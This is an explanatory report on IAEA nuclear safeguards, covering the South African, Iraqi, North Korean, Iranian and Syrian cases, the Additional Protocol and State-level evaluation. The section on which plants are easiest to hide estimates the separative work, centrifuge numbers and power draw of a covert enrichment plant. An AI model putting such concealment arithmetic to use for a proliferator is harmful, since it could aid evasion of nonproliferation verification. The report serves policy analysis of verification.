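| Enriching fuel for the Koeberg power station | 24,700 kg |
| Making highly enriched uranium for weapons | 295,000 kg |

The last row implies about 758 kg of uranium-235 in the weapons material. South Africa had not published the amount it reported to the IAEA, but it had said that the 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran inferred a discrepancy of 88 to 105 kg, around four significant quantities. The upper figure follows from South Africa's statement, and the lower one rests on a guess that officials would have said "six times" if they could. He also argued on statistical grounds that a better measurement of the tails could increase the discrepancy as easily as eliminate it, in response to the AEC's view that the missing uranium-235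 was in the tails.

The IAEA therefore needed evidence that didn't depend on the tails. It examined thousands of operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given when it was running, how many enrichment stages were available and how much material it lost to chemical reactions. Electricity use was a useful check because enrichment requires power, but the electricity records began only in 1980, after the plant had made the uranium for the first weapon.

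The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that further work on the records had substantially reduced the apparent discrepancy. The agency considered it reasonable to conclude that the uranium-235 balance was consistent and that the plant could have produced the declared amount. It did not publish the size of the remaining gap, so outsiders could not test that judgement. A discrepancy at a second, larger plant was still unresolved, though that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

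South Africa had also kept quiet about the weapons for most of this time. In 1992, acting on outside information, the IAEA team visited Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where it found a metal building with a large concrete ramp. It correctly reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there, but South Africa had dug two shafts at the site in the 1970s for such a test. De Klerk disclosed the weapons programme on 24 March 1993, a day after officials finished destroying most of its classified documents.

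Inspectors then received access to every weapons site they asked to visit. Records of the highly enriched uranium matched the AEC's accounts, and the IAEA concluded that all of it had come back. The IAEA could not do the same check for the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because the programme had treated it as ordinary metal and kept no records of its transfer. It could say only that it saw no sign that substantial amounts were missing.

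### Were Iraq and North Korea the same failure?

Safeguards failed at different stages in Iraq and North Korea, although people often cite the two cases together as proof that safeguards could not catch a determined cheat. Both States had comprehensive agreements, and in both cases the declared material gave no sign of how much the State had left out. The IAEA did not detect Iraq's enrichment programme before the war because it had found no discrepancy and so had no reason to request a special inspection. In North Korea, it found a discrepancy within months of the initial report, worked out where to look next and asked to go there, but it could not make the government grant access.

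The difference is partly due to the route each State took. North Korea's undeclared plutonium had passed through a laboratory that it showed to inspectors. A separate, secret plant would have left no traces there. Timing also mattered. If North Korea had brought its agreement into force in the late 1980s, as the treaty required, inspectors would probably not have taken swipes, because they were not yet using them to look for undeclared work. They might then have missed the extra campaigns, as they missed Iraq's calutron experiments at Tuwaitha. The North Korean case is therefore some evidence that inspectors had become better at detection after Iraq, although they still needed American satellite images to find the waste sites.

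The IAEA accepted South Africa's account despite an initial gap that Cochran put at several significant quantities, yet it reported North Korea to the Security Council over an amount that might have been only grams. The difference was defensible because South Africa let inspectors keep testing its explanation, while North Korea stopped them. Hooper concludes that the IAEA can't verify that a declaration is complete without a high level of cooperation, including access to people and places that a State has no legal duty to provide. Iraq after 1991 is a partial exception. Inspectors uncovered its programme against the government's will, but they had powers that the Security Council granted after Iraq's military defeat.

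The two failures also called for different remedies. More information and wider access, which the IAEA's members later negotiated in the Additional Protocol, might have exposed Iraq's plants earlier. In North Korea, the IAEA already knew which two sites it needed to see, but only other governments could have put enough pressure on the country to open them.

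## The Additional Protocol and the legal duty to check completeness

After Iraq, the IAEA's members had to decide whether searching for undeclared material was already part of the agency's job or a new task that each State would first have to accept. The IAEA's board decided in the early 1990s that it was already part of the job, but some lawyers and governments still dispute this.

### Paragraph 2 and the board's decisions

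Laura Rockwood defends the board's view in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014). She worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013 and was responsible for the legal side of safeguards, so she is defending a position she helped to shape.

Her main evidence is the word "all" in paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153, which sets out the IAEA's duty to apply safeguards. During the negotiations, one State proposed that inspection should be "concerned solely with the material reported upon by the State". The others rejected this and kept "all". IAEA staff also told the negotiators that a deliberate failure to report material might itself imply diversion.

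Other paragraphs support her reading. Paragraph 19, which the board used against North Korea, refers to material "required to be safeguarded", and that includes material a State should have declared but did not. Paragraph 73 allows special inspections, which would be hard to explain if the IAEA could check only what a State had listed.

The board repeatedly acted on the same view before the Additional Protocol existed. In September 1991, the board and the General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members, asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. In February 1992, the board reaffirmed in general terms that the IAEA had the right to ensure that all material in peaceful activities was under safeguards. A year later, the board called it essential to "assess the completeness" of North Korea's initial report. In 1995, it concluded that the safeguards system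 should be designed to verify that declarations are correct and complete.

### The narrower reading

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, disagrees. Writing mostly about Iran, he has argued that a comprehensive agreement authorises the IAEA to verify that a State has not diverted declared material, and that a mandate to look for undeclared material comes only with an Additional Protocol.

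Supporters of this reading can point to paragraphs 1 and 2, which say that safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement". Most of those terms concern reports, records, agreed strategic points and limits on inspection time, and they make sense only for material the IAEA already knows about. On this view, "all" describes what the State must submit to safeguards, and the rest of the agreement limits what the IAEA may do to check. The board is also part of the IAEA, which is only one of the two parties to each agreement, so the board arguably can't expand the State's duties by passing a resolution.

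Several governments raised similar objections after 2012, when Russia began to criticise the IAEA's plans for assessing each State as a whole. Russia's criticism surprised Rockwood, because Russia has no comprehensive agreement and had supported the earlier reforms. Some critics said that the decisions on South Africa and North Korea applied only to those countries, and that a chairman's summary of a board meeting was not a formal decision. Others accepted that the IAEA could follow up signs of undeclared work but denied that it could go looking for them.

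Rockwood replies that all comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, and that the board used a chairman's summary even to report Romania's violation to the Security Council. She likens following up signs without looking for them to a story Hans Blix told in 1995, about a man who searched for his key under a street lamp because it was easier to look there, though he had lost it elsewhere.

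The drafting history is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because the negotiators considered and rejected an explicit version of the narrow reading. The critics have a stronger argument about access. A duty to ensure that safeguards cover everything does not give inspectors the right to enter a particular place, and the agreement gives them few such rights beyond declared plants. No court or arbitration tribunal has ruled on the question.

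The answer matters most for States without an Additional Protocol. If Rockwood is right, the IAEA can confront such a State with satellite images or another government's intelligence, demand an explanation, request a special inspection and report a refusal to the board. Joyner's reading would let the State reply that the question is outside its agreement. Rockwood warned in 2014 that Iran, which was not then applying a protocol, could use this narrow reading to block an investigation. Even on her reading, the IAEA has limited means of checking whether such a State's declaration is complete. By policy, it does not report that a State has no undeclared material unless the State has a protocol.

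### Programme 93+2

At the end of 1993, the IAEA's staff began work on reforms they hoped to finish in two years, so they called the project Programme 93+2. They divided their proposals into measures the IAEA could already take and measures that needed new consent from each State.

The first group included swiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material in places that inspectors already had the right to enter, and making wider use of published information and satellite images. The IAEA would also evaluate its findings by checking whether everything it knew about a country was consistent, instead of judging each plant separately as it had in Iraq.

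The second group covered information that States did not have to provide and places that inspectors could not normally visit. For example, inspectors needed no new agreement to take swipe samples inside a declared laboratory, but they did need one to take them in an unexplained building next door. The IAEA records that its staff revised their draft after consultations and written comments from members, and gave the board a formal draft in June 1996. A committee open to all members then negotiated the final text, which the board approved in May 1997 as INFCIRC/540.

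The result was a model for individual agreements, so it binds a State only once that State's own protocol is in force. According to the foreword of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a protocol to a comprehensive agreement must contain all the measures in the model. A non-nuclear-weapon State can therefore refuse the protocol but can't accept only parts of it. The five nuclear-weapon States could choose which measures to accept.

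Putting the new powers in a separate agreement also let critics ask why the IAEA needed a protocol if it already had to verify completeness. Rockwood answers that the duty comes from the comprehensive agreement, while the protocol gives the IAEA better tools for carrying it out.

### What the State has to add

A comprehensive agreement mainly covers nuclear material. Suppose a government laboratory builds a centrifuge and spins it empty to test the bearings. The test uses no uranium, so the State has nothing to enter in its accounts, although the work could be a step towards a secret enrichment plant. Article 2 of the protocol requires the State to declare this work.

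The main additions are:

- **Research without nuclear material.** The State describes work on the fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, wherever it takes place. For private research, it has to make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and some kinds of waste treatment.
- **Buildings.** For every nuclear site, the State supplies a map and describes each building and its use, including buildings that contain no nuclear material.
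- **Mines and early-stage uranium.** The State gives the location, status and capacity of its uranium mines and mills, and reports larger stocks of material that is not yet pure enough for full accounting.
- **Manufacturing.** Annex I lists activities such as making centrifuge rotors, and the State reports where they take place and on what scale.
- **Trade.** The State reports exports of the equipment and non-nuclear materials in Annex II every quarter. If the IAEA asks, the importing State has 60 days to confirm a delivery.
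- **Plans.** The State outlines how it expects its fuel cycle to develop over the next ten years.

States must submit their first declaration within 180 days after the protocol enters into force, and they must update most of the information every year. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that Annex II covers items for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors.

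These entries give the IAEA more facts to compare. If a State declares no enrichment research but another State reports selling it centrifuge parts, staff have a discrepancy to investigate even though no uranium is missing from any account. In its 2003 bulletin, the IAEA compared such inconsistencies to the anomalies inspectors find in nuclear accounts, since staff must resolve both before reaching a conclusion.

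The lists of equipment, however, are badly out of date. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, trace Annex II to the October 1995 control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear exports. By 2019 the suppliers had reached the thirteenth revision of their list, but the IAEA had not updated either annex. The board could update them without renegotiating any protocol, because a change it adopts on expert advice takes effect for everyone after four months. IAEA staff proposed a review in 2006, noting among other gaps that the IAEA had no routine way to track equipment removed from closed plants and stored. The committee considering the proposal could not agree on any recommendations. Rockwood and colleagues say that Iran led the resistance, and that the misuse of intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had made other States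 suspicious too.

The protocol also does not require a State to declare research on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb, such as the explosives that compress the core. Newer lists of fuel-cycle equipment would not fix this. The drafters worded the title of Annex II so that the board could later add equipment for such research, but the board has not done so.

### Where inspectors may go

The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA make visits called complementary access. The IAEA's rights depend on the kind of place it wants to visit, and it has to give the State written notice with its reasons. Both critics and supporters sometimes wrongly describe the protocol as allowing inspections "anywhere, anytime".

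| Place | Grounds for access | Can the State offer an alternative? |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | To make sure that nothing undeclared is there | No |
| Declared mines, mills and stores of early-stage material | To make sure that nothing undeclared is there | No |
| A decommissioned plant | To confirm that it is no longer usable | No |
| Declared research or manufacturing elsewhere | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Yes, if it cannot give access |
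| Any other place the IAEA names | To take environmental samples that could resolve a question or inconsistency | Yes, if it cannot give access |

The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or a check of its design, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. This largely solves the problem of the unexplained building next to a declared plant, because inspectors no longer need a specific suspicion to ask to see inside it.

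Away from nuclear sites, the IAEA normally has to let the State explain an inconsistency before it asks to visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. At a place the State has not declared, inspectors begin by taking samples. If the samples don't settle the matter, they can look around and use radiation detectors. If the State says it cannot let inspectors in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or by other means.

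Iraq's programme before 1991 shows the difference. A protocol would have let inspectors ask to see the other buildings at Tuwaitha, a declared site, without giving evidence of wrongdoing. The calutron plant at Tarmiya was not declared, so they would have needed some reason to name it in a request, and Iraq could have offered them samples from nearby instead of access.

The protocol also forbids the IAEA from checking the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors choose only a few of the declared places to visit. This reassured States that they had not agreed to a second inspection system as intensive as the one for nuclear material, but it also means that inspectors never visit many of the places.

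### Managed access and wide-area sampling

A State can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, keep the site safe and secure, or prevent inspectors from learning how to build sensitive equipment. It might cover a control panel, switch off a screen or lead inspectors along a fixed route. These arrangements must still allow the IAEA to establish that nothing undeclared is going on there. At a centrifuge workshop, for example, the operator might hide the shape of a rotor but let inspectors wipe the workbench for traces of uranium.

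National law can set further limits. The U.S. Code bars inspectors from financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data unless the protocol requires access to them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Complementary Access* (2015) provides for IAEA requests to visit places the United States has not declared, but the U.S. protocol lets the country withhold access for national security reasons. Non-nuclear-weapon States have no such general exemption.

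Article 9 provides for wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or plants at many points to look for undeclared work across a region. This is the closest the protocol comes to a general search, but the IAEA cannot use it yet because its board has not approved the method and procedures. Inspectors currently take samples under the protocol at particular places.

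### South Korea's disclosure

South Korea signed an Additional Protocol in 1999 and brought it into force in February 2004. That August, when it submitted its first declaration, it told the IAEA that scientists at a research institute in Daejeon had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced only about 0.2 g, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a maximum of 77%. The government said that a small group of scientists had acted on their own, and that it had found out only in June 2004.

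In November 2004, the IAEA's director general also reported that South Korean scientists had separated about 0.7 g of plutonium in 1982, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. In the same period, South Korea had made about 150 kg of natural uranium metal without declaring it, and it later used some of this metal in the laser experiments.

The protocol probably helped reveal the enrichment work. Officials had to find out what their laboratories were doing in order to declare research that used no nuclear material, and scientists knew that inspectors could now ask to see those laboratories. But the IAEA had already found traces of plutonium in samples it took in the 1990s under the existing agreement, and the South Korean government chose to report the laser experiments. A government that had ordered such work and wanted to hide it could have left it out of the new declaration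 as well.

The board called South Korea's failures to report a matter of serious concern, but noted that the amounts were small and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It did not report the country to the Security Council. Yet in 1992 it had reported Romania to the Council "for information purposes", although Romania had also voluntarily disclosed a violation involving a small amount of plutonium. A State deciding whether to disclose old violations therefore could not be sure how the board would respond.

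### Which States have accepted it

In April 2003, 32 Additional Protocols were in force. By March 2019, 128 States with comprehensive agreements had one in force, according to Rockwood and colleagues. Figures in the EU statement published by EEAS put the number at 138 at the end of 2025. The IAEA counted 182 States with comprehensive agreements that year, so 44 had no protocol in force.

Growth has therefore slowed to fewer than two States a year, and some of the newest States to join have very little to inspect. The IAEA reports that protocols entered into force for Timor-Leste and for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in the year to June 2025. It counted 144 protocols in force at that time, including those of the five nuclear-weapon States and India, which are narrower than the model protocol.

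Some of the States still without a protocol have substantial nuclear activities. In 2019, Rockwood and colleagues named Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela among the IAEA's priorities for this reason. Iran applied a protocol for two periods without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021.

Some governments know little about the protocol or lack the staff to carry it out, and training can help them. Others refuse for political reasons. Egypt objects to taking on more duties while Israel stays outside the NPT. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil rejected any additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon States had made progress on disarmament. Brazil also has centrifuge technology to protect and a nuclear submarine programme, so disarmament may not be its only concern. Argentina shares the regional inspectorate ABACC with Brazil, which makes it awkward for either country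 to adopt the protocol alone.

These States are within their rights, because the NPT requires a comprehensive agreement but does not mention a protocol. Refusing a protocol is also not evidence that a State is hiding anything. But refusal puts little direct pressure on the nuclear-weapon States to disarm, and it leaves the refusing State's neighbours with less assurance that the State has no secret programme.

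Suppliers could discourage states from refusing a protocol by making it a condition of export. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group debated for about a decade whether to require one for all nuclear exports. In 2011 they settled on a narrower rule that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have a protocol in force. As an interim alternative, they accepted a regional accounting arrangement approved by the IAEA's board, so Argentina and Brazil can still qualify without a protocol.

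## Finding material and sites that were not declared

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can ask to visit a place that a State has not declared, but the IAEA must first name the place and give a reason. It finds evidence for these requests in dust samples from places inspectors can already enter, and in satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and tips from other governments.

### From a cotton swipe to a result

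Processing uranium or plutonium leaves particles of the material on floors, benches and equipment, and cleaning rarely removes them all. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which began analysing such particles in the 1990s, says they can reveal past as well as current work.

Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths 10 cm square, bag each cloth separately and send them to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf. They also take check samples before the inspection to help show whether they brought contamination with them. Staff at Seibersdorf screen the cloths for radioactivity and for the main elements present. According to the IAEA, they replace the names of the country and place with a code, and add test samples to the batches they send to outside laboratories. A laboratory whose government is hostile to the inspected State therefore doesn't know which State a sample came from,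 and if it invented results it would risk getting a test sample wrong. In 2021, 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80% of the more than 470 samples that inspectors collected.

The IAEA reports that it can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on a swipe. A ball of uranium oxide weighing a trillionth of a gram would be about half a micrometre across, less than a hundredth of the width of a human hair.

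Laboratories usually analyse a sample in two ways. In bulk analysis, they measure all the uranium and plutonium on the cloth together. In particle analysis, they pick out single particles and measure the isotopes in each one. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 60%. Bulk analysis would give an average of about 0.77% uranium-235, barely above the 0.71% in natural uranium. Particle analysis could reveal the enriched particle if the laboratory picks it out. However, bulk analysis is more sensitive overall and covers everything on the cloth.

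The share of uranium-235 in a particle shows how far the uranium was enriched. Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature and forms when uranium-235 captures a neutron without splitting, so a particle that contains it probably includes uranium from a reactor. Plutonium isotopes give clues to how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Americium shows when the plutonium was separated from the fuel, as it did for the samples from North Korea in 1992.

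Uranium is much harder to date. Chemists measure how much of its uranium-234 has decayed into thorium-230, a process with a half-life of about 245,000 years. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is enriched to 90%, about 1% of those atoms are uranium-234, and about 7,000 will have decayed into thorium 20 years after purification. In natural uranium, only about 0.005% of the atoms are uranium-234, so a particle of the same size and age would contain about 40 thorium atoms. Dating a single small particle of natural uranium is therefore close to impossible.

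Sample results take months. Inspectors took samples in Syria on 23 June 2008, and the IAEA gave Syria the results on 22 October, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reports that the number of samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, while the network of outside laboratories hardly grew, and that processing takes a month longer than in 2019. Sampling is therefore a poor way to detect a diversion that inspectors want to catch within a month, but it is much better suited to uncovering old work.

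### The highly enriched particles in Iran

In 2003, inspectors took swipe samples at a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz before Iran had put any uranium into it. Laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium in the samples. Iran had declared no enrichment and had told the IAEA that it developed its centrifuges without foreign help. Samples that inspectors took in August at the Kalaye Electric Company, a centrifuge workshop in Tehran, also contained highly enriched uranium particles, although Iran had substantially altered the building before letting inspectors sample it.

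Iran might have enriched the uranium itself or imported it. It gave a third explanation: the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts it had bought abroad, which meant giving up its claim to have worked alone.

The IAEA could test Iran's explanation. If imported parts had brought in the particles, similar parts in the supplier's country should have the same mixtures of isotopes on them, and parts made in Iran should have only what had rubbed off from the imports. In early results, the imported parts had both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium on them, but the Iranian parts had mostly low-enriched uranium. The IAEA asked why they would differ if all the contamination had the same source.

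In May 2005 the IAEA obtained centrifuge components from Pakistan, the source of Iran's centrifuge design, and compared the particles on them with those found in Iran. In September it reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium had come from.

The laboratories had been right that the particles were highly enriched uranium, but Iran had probably not made them. The particles still helped to expose a foreign supplier and undeclared work in Iran. In October 2003, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with undeclared uranium between 1998 and 2002, which its safeguards agreement required it to report. Tracing most of the particles took about two years because the best evidence was in another country. Since 2019, inspectors have had to investigate more unexplained particles in Iran.

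### Images, purchases, papers and tips

Satellite images show when construction began, how large a building is and what pipes and power lines run to it, but not what happens inside. Trade records can show what a State bought for the building. Many of these goods have non-nuclear uses, so the IAEA also looks at who bought them, in what quantity, and whether the buyer's explanation matches the shipping papers.

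Scientific papers can describe work that a State has not declared. The IAEA used some in Syria after inspectors in 2008 and 2009 found uranium particles at a small research reactor and could not match them to anything in the country's accounts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that Syria first suggested the particles came from laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but further samples did not support this. Syria then said that scientists had made tens of grams of a uranium compound, uranyl nitrate, from concentrate produced at a pilot plant in Homs. The IAEA asked about publications that described different experiments from the ones Syria had declared, and in April 2011 inspectors visited Homs and took samples. The results were consistent with Syria's revised explanation, which involved unreported work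 on a very small scale, so the IAEA returned the matter to routine inspection.

Governments can also give the IAEA intelligence it can't collect itself, such as photographs from inside a secret building. Some of it is false. In early 2003 the United States passed on letters that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. IAEA staff compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and concluded within weeks that they were forgeries.

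The IAEA protects itself against forgery mainly by looking for evidence that the informant does not control. It can buy satellite images, take samples and ask the accused State for records. Someone who forges a photograph of a reactor vessel cannot easily make old commercial satellite images show a building of the right size with the right water supply. Matching evidence from two governments is weaker support, because they may have shared it with each other before giving it to the IAEA.

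A selective tip is harder to guard against than a false one because everything in it may be genuine. The government providing it can leave out evidence that would help the accused State, or wait until the information is no longer useful to inspectors. It can also forbid the IAEA to show the evidence to the accused State, which then cannot respond properly. In the Syrian case, the IAEA's director general publicly asked governments to hand over the information they had and to let him share it with Syria.

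### The building at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. According to accounts collected in Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), Israeli agents had copied photographs of its interior from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna in March 2007. By the end of October 2007, Syria had removed equipment, buried the rest of the building and levelled the ground. The IAEA did not receive the allegation that the building was a nuclear reactor until April 2008. It complained that the bombing and the late information had severely hampered its work.

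Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. Their samples contained chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the building was a military installation and that the uranium must have come from Israeli missiles. It also objected that one sample contained only three uranium particles, and that four others taken within 30 metres contained none. The IAEA (2009) replied that the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape were all inconsistent with uranium munitions. Israel provided no further information about its weapons.

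The IAEA tested several of Syria's other explanations without returning to the site:

| Evidence | Syria's explanation | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|---|
| The building | It was for missiles | Its layout was unsuitable for missiles and matched a reactor of the alleged type |
| Pumps and pipes from the river | They supplied a civilian water treatment plant 5 km away | Before the strike, the pipes ran to the building and back to the river, and Syria connected the treatment plant only afterwards |
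| Large purchases of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding | It was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals | The shipping papers gave the use as acid filtration, and Syria's atomic energy agency stopped deliveries after the strike |

The water supply mattered because the alleged reactor would have produced 25 megawatts of heat, about as much as the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. If the cooling water warmed by 10°C as it passed through, the reactor would have needed about 600 litres a second. The IAEA judged that the pumps could supply enough.

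Two governments provided images taken soon after the bombing, in which analysts could make out a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for spent fuel. The IAEA also bought a radar image, which matched them as far as its resolution allowed. Other evidence was inconclusive. Inspectors had found graphite, which this type of reactor needs, but the particles were too small to test for purity. They had also found types of stainless steel that are suitable for reactors but have other uses.

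In 2008 the IAEA said it could not exclude a non-nuclear purpose for the building. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. No single piece of evidence was decisive, but Syria's explanations had failed the checks the IAEA could make, and Syria had offered no documents to support them. The agency argued that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible and that it has to draw reasonable inferences from everything it knows. The board found Syria in non-compliance that June and reported it to the Security Council.

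The IAEA could not reach a judgement about three other places allegedly connected with the reactor. On 2 May 2008 it asked to visit them, and satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers soon afterwards. Syria refused access, arguing that the places were military and so outside its safeguards agreement. The IAEA answered that comprehensive safeguards agreements do not exempt military sites.

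### What Syria disclosed after Assad

Inspectors took samples at the three places in 2024. The Arms Control Association (2025) reports that they found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, some consistent with converting uranium concentrate into oxide. Syria's new government, which took over when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, said it had no information that could explain the particles. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel* reports that in September 2025 the IAEA drew no conclusion about what the particles meant.

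In a letter of 17 July 2026, Syria told the IAEA about another undeclared site and invited the agency to inspect it, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, more than seven significant quantities. About 55 tonnes were in fuel rods, and the rest was scrap and waste. The IAEA also identified the plant that had made the fuel and a location linked to planned reprocessing. Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor.

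The reactor had never run, and nobody has reported finding separated plutonium. If it had run at 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would have produced nearly 7 kg of plutonium annually, most of a significant quantity. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi called the reactor a very serious proliferation concern but said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". The former inspector Robert Kelley sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme. In Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, he suggests that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea.

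The board ended the case on 9 September 2026. News reports differ on how certain the IAEA now is that the bombed building was a reactor. Murphy wrote that the agency had confirmed it, while Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* kept the older wording, "very likely". The fuel makes any other explanation of the building hard to believe.

The discoveries support the IAEA's 2011 judgement, but they also show that it had missed dozens of tonnes of uranium, which stayed hidden for almost 19 years after the strike. The IAEA was investigating Syria for most of that time. Its samples and images had pointed to a nuclear programme, but it found the metal because a new government told it where to go. Other States may have known more. Shortly before the IAEA's visit, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israel had spent two years monitoring a Syrian store of nuclear material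 called "Site 99". It is unclear whether this is where inspectors found the metal.

### Which plants are easiest to hide

A working reactor is the easiest kind of plant to find, because it has to release heat. Warm water in a river or steam from a cooling tower can show up in infrared images. But a reactor under construction gives off no such heat. Satellite images show that Syria began building at Dair Alzour between April and August 2001, and Syria worked there for six years without the IAEA learning of it. It also added false walls and roof sections to disguise the building's shape.

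A reprocessing plant needs thick shielding and remote handling equipment, but from outside it can look like any other industrial building. When its operator cuts up and dissolves spent fuel, the fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is difficult to trap. Instruments downwind can detect the gas, but civilian reprocessing plants have released so much of it that a small addition can be hard to distinguish at a distance. There may also be little time to detect the gas, because an operator with a small stock of fuel might finish reprocessing it in a few months.

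Centrifuge plants are much harder to find. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, if the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails. At 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, a plant that did this in a year would draw about 60 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets. Gaseous diffusion, an older method that uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, would need 1.5 megawatts. If each centrifuge produced five units a year, the operator would need about 1,100 of them, which could fit in an ordinary industrial building or underground. The uranium gas inside centrifuges is below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak mostly draws air in instead of letting uranium out.

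A State could make the hidden plant smaller still by feeding it uranium already enriched to 4%. This would reduce the work to about 1,400 units, if the plant left its tails at the enrichment level of natural uranium. But the plant would need roughly 750 kg of the enriched uranium, and if the State took it from a declared plant, inspectors there could notice. Otherwise the State would have to make the uranium gas in a secret conversion plant, which is more likely to leak than the centrifuges.

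The known cases give little basis for putting a percentage on the chance of finding an undeclared enrichment plant. An Iranian exile group exposed Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France exposed a second Iranian plant, at Fordow, in 2009. Neither had begun enriching at the time. But in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. It said the hall contained 2,000 centrifuges. Nobody can count the plants that stayed hidden, so any estimate of the odds depends on assumptions about how large a plant would be, how much it would leak and how many people would know about it.

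## How the IAEA reaches a conclusion about a whole State

The IAEA reports a conclusion on almost every State with a safeguards agreement once a year, even though nobody can quantify its chance of finding a hidden enrichment plant. Its staff base each conclusion on everything they know about the State's nuclear work, an approach they call the State-level concept. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013) describes the approach, and the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (IAEA, 2014) adds detail that governments had asked for.

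### Comparing everything known about a State

For each State, a team called the State evaluation group collects three kinds of information: what the State has declared, what inspectors have found, and what outsiders have published or passed on. Most of it comes from the State and the inspectors. The outside material includes satellite images. The agency acquired more than 2,800 of these in 2025, according to Xinhua, or about 15 per State on average.

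The group looks for contradictions. A satellite image might show a building that is missing from the State's site map, or a scientific paper might describe experiments with material the State has not reported. The IAEA then asks the State to explain. Many of the explanations are mundane, and the IAEA's examples include arithmetic mistakes in inventory change reports.

The group writes up its findings in a State evaluation report, which a director in the safeguards department must approve. An internal committee reviews the report and recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who presents the conclusions for all States to the board each year. The board then authorises the agency to publish a short statement. The agency keeps the evaluation reports internal, so the public learns the conclusion about a State but sees little of the evidence for it.

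### Mapping the routes to weapon material

From the late 1980s, inspectors worked from the Safeguards Criteria, a list of tasks for each type of plant. It set how often they visited and how thoroughly they checked, on the assumption that any State might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Two identical reactors in different countries therefore got much the same inspections, whatever else the countries had. The list did not explain what the tasks were for, and the IAEA acknowledged in 2014 that its staff had focused more on completing them than on achieving their purposes.

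Acquisition path analysis starts with the State as a whole rather than individual plants. Staff identify every technically plausible route by which the State could obtain material for a weapon, divide each route into steps, and make detecting each step an objective. In one of the IAEA's examples, a State has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could divert uranium from the conversion plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate them in the reactor, and separate the plutonium at a secret plant. The last column of the table lists some measures that could help detect each step.

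| Step | Place | What the IAEA tries to detect | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take uranium | Declared conversion plant | Diversion of declared material | Material balances, inspections |
| Make targets | Secret workshop | Undeclared activity | Trade data, complementary access |
| Irradiate targets | Declared reactor | Undeclared production at a declared plant | Inspections, monitoring of reactor power |
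| Separate plutonium | Secret plant | Undeclared activity | Environmental samples at research institutes, scientific papers, complementary access |

The IAEA needs to notice only one of the four steps the State has to complete. If the agency had a 30% chance of noticing each step, and the chances were independent, it would have a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance of noticing at least one. The real chances are unlikely to be independent, because a State that hides one step well probably hides the others well too, which would lower the 76% figure.

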